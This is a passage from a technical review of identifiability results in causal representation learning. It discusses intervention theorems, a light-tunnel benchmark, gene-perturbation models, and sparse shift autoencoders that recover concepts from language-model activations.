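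In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that such a set is enough when the mixing and the causal model are both linear, even if the learner does not know the groups. They use do interventions, which cut each target off from its causes and set its noise to zero. The targets then add no variation to the data, so the observations span only the directions of the untouched variables. The only direction common to all experiments that leave variable j untouched is the direction of j itself. To recover the graph as well, the theorem uses observational data at two noise levels, with a different ratio of noise variances for each variable.

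The paper also bounds the error in the estimated mixing matrix when the number of samples n is limited. The error falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. An earlier bound for single-variable interventions, which Lee and colleagues cite, falls as n^(−1/4), so halving that bound takes sixteen times as much.

This result seems to contradict a lemma by Varici and colleagues, according to which a strongly separating set of 2⌈log₂ d⌉ perfect interventions may not be enough. The lemma is about stochastic interventions, whose targets keep varying. Its proof uses two variables and two datasets, and numbers make the problem visible. Let V1 normally have variance 1, and let V2 = V1 + U2, where U2 has variance 6. In dataset A an experimenter raises the variance of V1 to 4. In dataset B the experimenter draws V2 independently, with variance 1. Now consider

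w1 = (V1 + 2·V2)/√5, w2 = (2·V1 − V2)/√5.

These are independent in both datasets, with variances 12 and 2 in A and variance 1 each in B. If all the noises are Gaussian, a model with two causally unrelated variables, one changed in each dataset, fits the data as well as the true model does. Do-interventions would have distinguished the two models, because fixing V1 puts the data on one line, fixing V2 puts them on another, and the two lines show the true directions.

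The counterexample has no observational dataset. Adding one would rule out the alternative, because w1 would have a variance of 6.6 instead of the predicted 1. The lemma therefore does not settle whether a logarithmic number of stochastic interventions could be enough for many variables when observational data are available. It is also consistent with an earlier proof by Bing and colleagues, reported by Varici and colleagues, that do-interventions on strongly separating sets are enough under linear mixing.

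### Environments of an unknown kind

Outside a laboratory, datasets may differ in ways that nobody designed. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows changes that are imperfect, affect several variables and have unknown targets. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. The main theorem assumes that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise.

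The proof starts with the variables that have no effects. Such a variable appears in the log density only through its own noise term, which is quadratic in that variable, so certain third derivatives of the log density are zero. Removing these variables and repeating the search gives the direction of every arrow. The theorem recovers the full graph. It also recovers each variable, up to mixing with any direct causes that also directly cause all of that variable's effects. In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, Z2 is recovered without mixing because Z1 does not directly cause Z3. Z3 has no effects, so it can still be mixed with its direct cause, Z2.

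The datasets must differ enough for many derivatives to vary independently. Counting the terms in the definition shows that two causally linked variables require at least eight environments, compared with three in the theorem for perfect interventions. Linear Gaussian models don't qualify because all their third derivatives are zero.

### Invariance without causation

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that about 30 identification results rely on the same idea. Some property of the latent variables stays the same across datasets or samples, and the learner requires its representation to have that property too. The property need not come from a causal mechanism.

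The density-ratio argument illustrates their point because, like Ahuja and colleagues' do-intervention theorem, it works on selected data. Suppose an archivist keeps each picture with a probability that rises with the height of Ball 2. Dividing the density of the kept pictures by that of all pictures gives a function of Ball 2's height alone, even though the two balls still depend on each other. A learner that requires this ratio to depend on only one coordinate will recover the height of Ball 2.

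## Whether the recovered variables are the ones people would name

Researchers usually illustrate latent variables with things people have words for, such as an object's position, shape or colour. It is tempting to conclude that an encoder trained on interventional data will return variables of this kind. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. A few variables produce the data through an invertible mixing function.
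2. Training finds the solution that the theorem describes.
3. The available data vary those variables separately.
4. The variables that vary separately are the ones people have concepts for.

The identifiability theorems assume that the mixing function is invertible and that the data vary enough. They do not show that training will succeed, or that people have names for the recovered variables.

### A light tunnel with known inputs

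In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested several methods on a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured light source at one end and a camera behind two rotating polarising filters. The experimenters set five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights, until the camera overexposes. The filters scale the light by the squared cosine of the angle between them, plus a small constant, so a 60-degree angle cuts the light to about a quarter. This dimming depends only on the difference between the two filter angles, but reflections off the filter frames reveal each angle separately. Different inputs therefore give different images, and a network trained with the true input values can recover all five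 inputs from new images.

However, the same inputs do not always give exactly the same image. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second and the camera adds noise, whose relative strength depends on the filter angles. This violates the assumption that an image is an exact function of the latent variables.

For Buchholz and colleagues' method, the experimenters drew the inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model, as its theorem requires. They collected 10,000 images without intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions. They also used a neural network to generate noise-free images of the same scenes. The table includes CITRIS, a time-series method that receives a record of which input the experimenter changed at each step.

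| Method and score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² with the right input (ideally 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with a wrong input (ideally 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Five variables form only ten pairs, so with 7.6 errors the graph was mostly wrong. It also varied greatly between training runs.

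A third method combines several views of the same system, such as the camera and a group of sensors, to recover the inputs that affect all of them. It recovered the three brightness levels from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although these sensors measure the angles almost directly. The part of the model that processed images had not learned to extract the angles, but a supervised network with the same architecture could.

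Gamella and colleagues distinguish failures caused by wrong assumptions from failures of optimisation. The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked fairly well on simulated images, so Gamella and colleagues attribute its failure on real images to the real mixing process, especially the noise. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones. Their failures probably have both kinds of cause, and the experiment cannot separate them. The team searched over many training settings and consulted some of the methods' developers, but could not rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data.

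They later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-developed the multiview method, and his colleagues. The erratum clarifies that the mixing process is injective, so different inputs give different images, and fixes an incorrect statement about the R² score for the multiview method. Because the inputs are correlated, a representation of one input partly predicts the others, so a high score for an input that the two views do not share does not by itself show that the method failed.

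The experimenters chose the causal links between the inputs, so the results do not show whether causal systems in nature meet the theorems' assumptions. They also did not test the algorithm of Ahuja and colleagues. Do-interventions would be easy in the tunnel, since an experimenter only has to leave one light at a fixed setting. But Theorem 1 of Ahuja and colleagues requires perfect reconstruction of the image, which is impossible from five numbers when flicker and camera noise also change the image.

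### Realistic simulations

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark than the light tunnel, which is one small device. It has 24 simulated scenes, including moving objects, robots and traffic, and all the latent variables are known. On three sets of images of physical processes, four causal methods, not including the algorithm of Ahuja and colleagues, reached average MCCs between 0.26 and 0.58. A supervised model reached 0.99.

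Three of the four methods had an average R² between 0.84 and 0.97, so they kept most of the information about the latent variables, but they mixed the variables together. Two of these methods are designed only for block recovery, so their theorems guarantee no more than this.

The method with the highest MCC is designed to recover each variable separately, but its theorem requires more environments than the four in the data. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments, the method's MCC rose clearly. Some of the low scores are therefore due to data that did not vary enough.

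The encoder's training task also matters. Li and colleagues trained the encoder on different tasks using one CausalVerse scene, a ball on a slope, while keeping the causal constraint fixed. MCC was 0.38 when the task was to fill in hidden parts of the image, 0.48 when it was to reconstruct the whole image, and 0.62 when it was to match two altered versions of the same image. An identifiability theorem describes the perfect solution and is little help in predicting which of these tasks will come closest to it.

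### Gene perturbations

Cell biologists have large amounts of real interventional data. In one widely used dataset, experimenters raised the activity of one or two of 105 chosen genes in each cell, then measured the activity of thousands of genes. The latent variables might be "programs", groups of genes that work together, but nobody knows what the true variables are.

In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) trained a model on cells with at most one perturbed gene and used it to predict the effects of perturbing 112 pairs of genes. The average R² was 0.98 over all 5,000 genes analyzed and 0.88 over the 20 that changed most, although the model got some pairs wrong.

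Good predictions of this kind do not show that the model found the true variables. Suppose V2 = V1 + U2, one perturbation raises V1 by 1, and another raises V2 by 1. Together they raise V2 by 2. A model that stores V1 and V1 + V2 gets the same answer, because its second coordinate rises by 3, and subtracting the rise of 1 in V1 leaves 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their theorem guarantees correct predictions for combinations, even though the imperfect interventions it covers leave such mixtures possible.

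De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, argue that the factors learned by such models are hard to match to known biological processes. Each unit in the first layer of their encoder therefore represents one process in a public catalogue and receives its input mainly from the genes listed there. The latent variables are built from combinations of these named processes. With 105 latent variables, this model predicted the effects of pairs of perturbations about as well as the original model (an error of 1.58 against 1.60). When each unit received input only from its listed genes, the error rose to 1.75. The names in this model come from the catalogue, not from the identifiability theorem.

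The same study found that both models assigned more than half of the perturbations to only one or two latent variables. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that this follows from assuming that each perturbation targets a single variable. A gene usually takes part in several processes, so one latent variable has to represent all of them. If another gene affects some of the same processes, its perturbation is assigned to the same variable.

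Two recent papers report more encouraging results. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), each learned component corresponds to a coherent group of genes. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports better predictions for unseen perturbations, and presents this as a sign that the theory stays informative when its assumptions hold only approximately. That may be true, but neither result can show that the model separated the latent variables correctly, because the true variables are unknown.

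### Variables that always change together

If a collection of reviews contains only enthusiastic film reviews and angry restaurant reviews, sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can tell from these reviews alone whether a difference between two texts is due to sentiment or topic. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use sentiment and topic to argue more generally that, for language models, identifiability concerns what can be recovered from the variation in the data, not what entities exist.

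They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can separate variables that earlier data left mixed.

An experimenter who intends to change every latent variable separately must already know something about them. Zhang and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own assumptions, since causal representation learning is supposed to start with unknown variables. They add that some variables, such as rainfall in a particular region, may be impossible to change.

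Even when the data separate the variables, people may not have names for them. The light tunnel's true variables are the settings of its controls, but someone describing the images would more naturally mention hue and overall brightness, which each depend on several controls. A method that recovered hue and brightness instead of the control settings would get a low MCC, although its variables would be easier to name. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a model may also contain structure that people would need new words to describe, and that using familiar labels can impose a meaning that is not there.

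### Finding concepts in a language model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for interpreting these vectors, describes each one as a combination of a few directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Without further assumptions, the directions are not guaranteed to be unique.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to differences between texts. For example, a description of a pretty, pink, matte, round frame differs from one of an ugly, grey, metallic, round frame in only three concepts, since the shape and object are the same. The method subtracts one text's activations from the other's and explains the difference with as few concept changes as possible.

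The theorem assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. Reconstructing the differences then recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear map, and sparsity removes the remaining ambiguity. Suppose half of the pairs change only sentiment and half change only topic. Describing each change in terms of sentiment and topic takes one nonzero number per pair, while using the sum and difference of the two concepts takes two, so the sparsest description is the correct one. But if every pair changes both concepts by unrelated amounts, both descriptions take two numbers, and sparsity does not distinguish them.

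More generally, for each concept, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs that leave the first unchanged. Each pair can still change many concepts. With three concepts, for example, it is enough for every pair to change two, as long as all three combinations of two occur.

The table gives the MCC between the learned coordinates and human labels, using activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The third column shows the score of the best of four ordinary sparse autoencoders for each dataset, and the last column shows the score of a linear classifier that had access to the labels.

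| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

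The largest gain came from word pairs whose concepts were correlated but changed only one at a time, which is where the theorem should help most. The gain was small on refusal and TruthfulQA. Nobody knows whether those datasets meet the theorem's conditions. The algorithm also departs from the theorem, because it limits the sum of the absolute changes instead of counting the nonzero changes. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim that their method is always better than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

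The theorem concerns an autoencoder trained under this constraint. It does not show that ordinary training leads different language models, or different sparse autoencoders, to the same concepts.

### What "concept" means in the theorems

Other theorems are about recovering concepts that need not be causal variables. According to Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use datasets that each satisfy some condition on a concept, and recover the linear subspace that represents the concept, up to a linear transformation. This result is weaker than recovering each variable separately, and the researcher must already know which condition defines each dataset.

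*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any latent variable whose distribution depends on an observed attribute, such as an environment or an intervention. The definition doesn't require people to recognise the concept. If the attribute changes only the means of two independent normal concepts with equal variance, the rotation problem from independent component analysis remains, because the means can be rotated along with the variables. Ruling out the rotation requires further assumptions, for instance that some attribute values change only one mean.

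A recovered variable must therefore still be named using outside information, such as labels. To change the gender of the pronouns in generated text, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the gender labels in a set of biographies to find the learned direction that best matched gender. Adding this direction to the model's activations produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than a direction from an ordinary sparse autoencoder needed.

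### Changing the world and changing a model

That pronoun experiment uses a different kind of intervention from those in the theorems of Ahuja and colleagues. When someone moves a ball and takes another picture, the change happens before the mixing function produces the data, so the new picture is evidence about which variables produce pictures. Adding a direction to a language model's activations leaves the text unchanged and alters only what the model computes from it, so the result is evidence about how the output depends on the activations.

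Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts, so their training data resemble the pictures of the ball, and the edits come afterwards as a test. A successful edit shows that a direction can control the output, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that it does not show that the model normally uses a matching variable. The direction may affect several concepts at once or work through a shortcut. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

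### Whether usefulness is enough

A researcher might not care whether a variable is the true one as long as it works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose choosing test tasks where success would be progress toward a larger goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. This avoids relying on measures such as reconstruction error, which can be low even when the learned variables are badly mixed.

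The reply is that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the larger goal. For example, a detector for dishonest answers might be responding to their style, and would then fail on dishonest answers written in another style. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that fail when the data change. With an identifiability theorem, the researcher would at least know which assumption to check.

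This is a good argument for testing assumptions, but it does not show that every useful method must recover each variable separately. The gene model can predict new combinations of perturbations even if its variables are mixed. When Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues gave their autoencoder more coordinates than there were concepts, its MCC fell substantially while its edits became more accurate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues themselves suggest that recovery up to an affine map is enough for classifying examples into two groups, and block recovery is enough for steering a model's behaviour. They think only editing individual facts requires recovering each variable separately.

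In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat learned variables as indirect measurements of the true ones, and ask when these measurements are good enough for a particular causal analysis. A thermometer with an unknown scale can show which of two rooms is warmer, but not by how many degrees.
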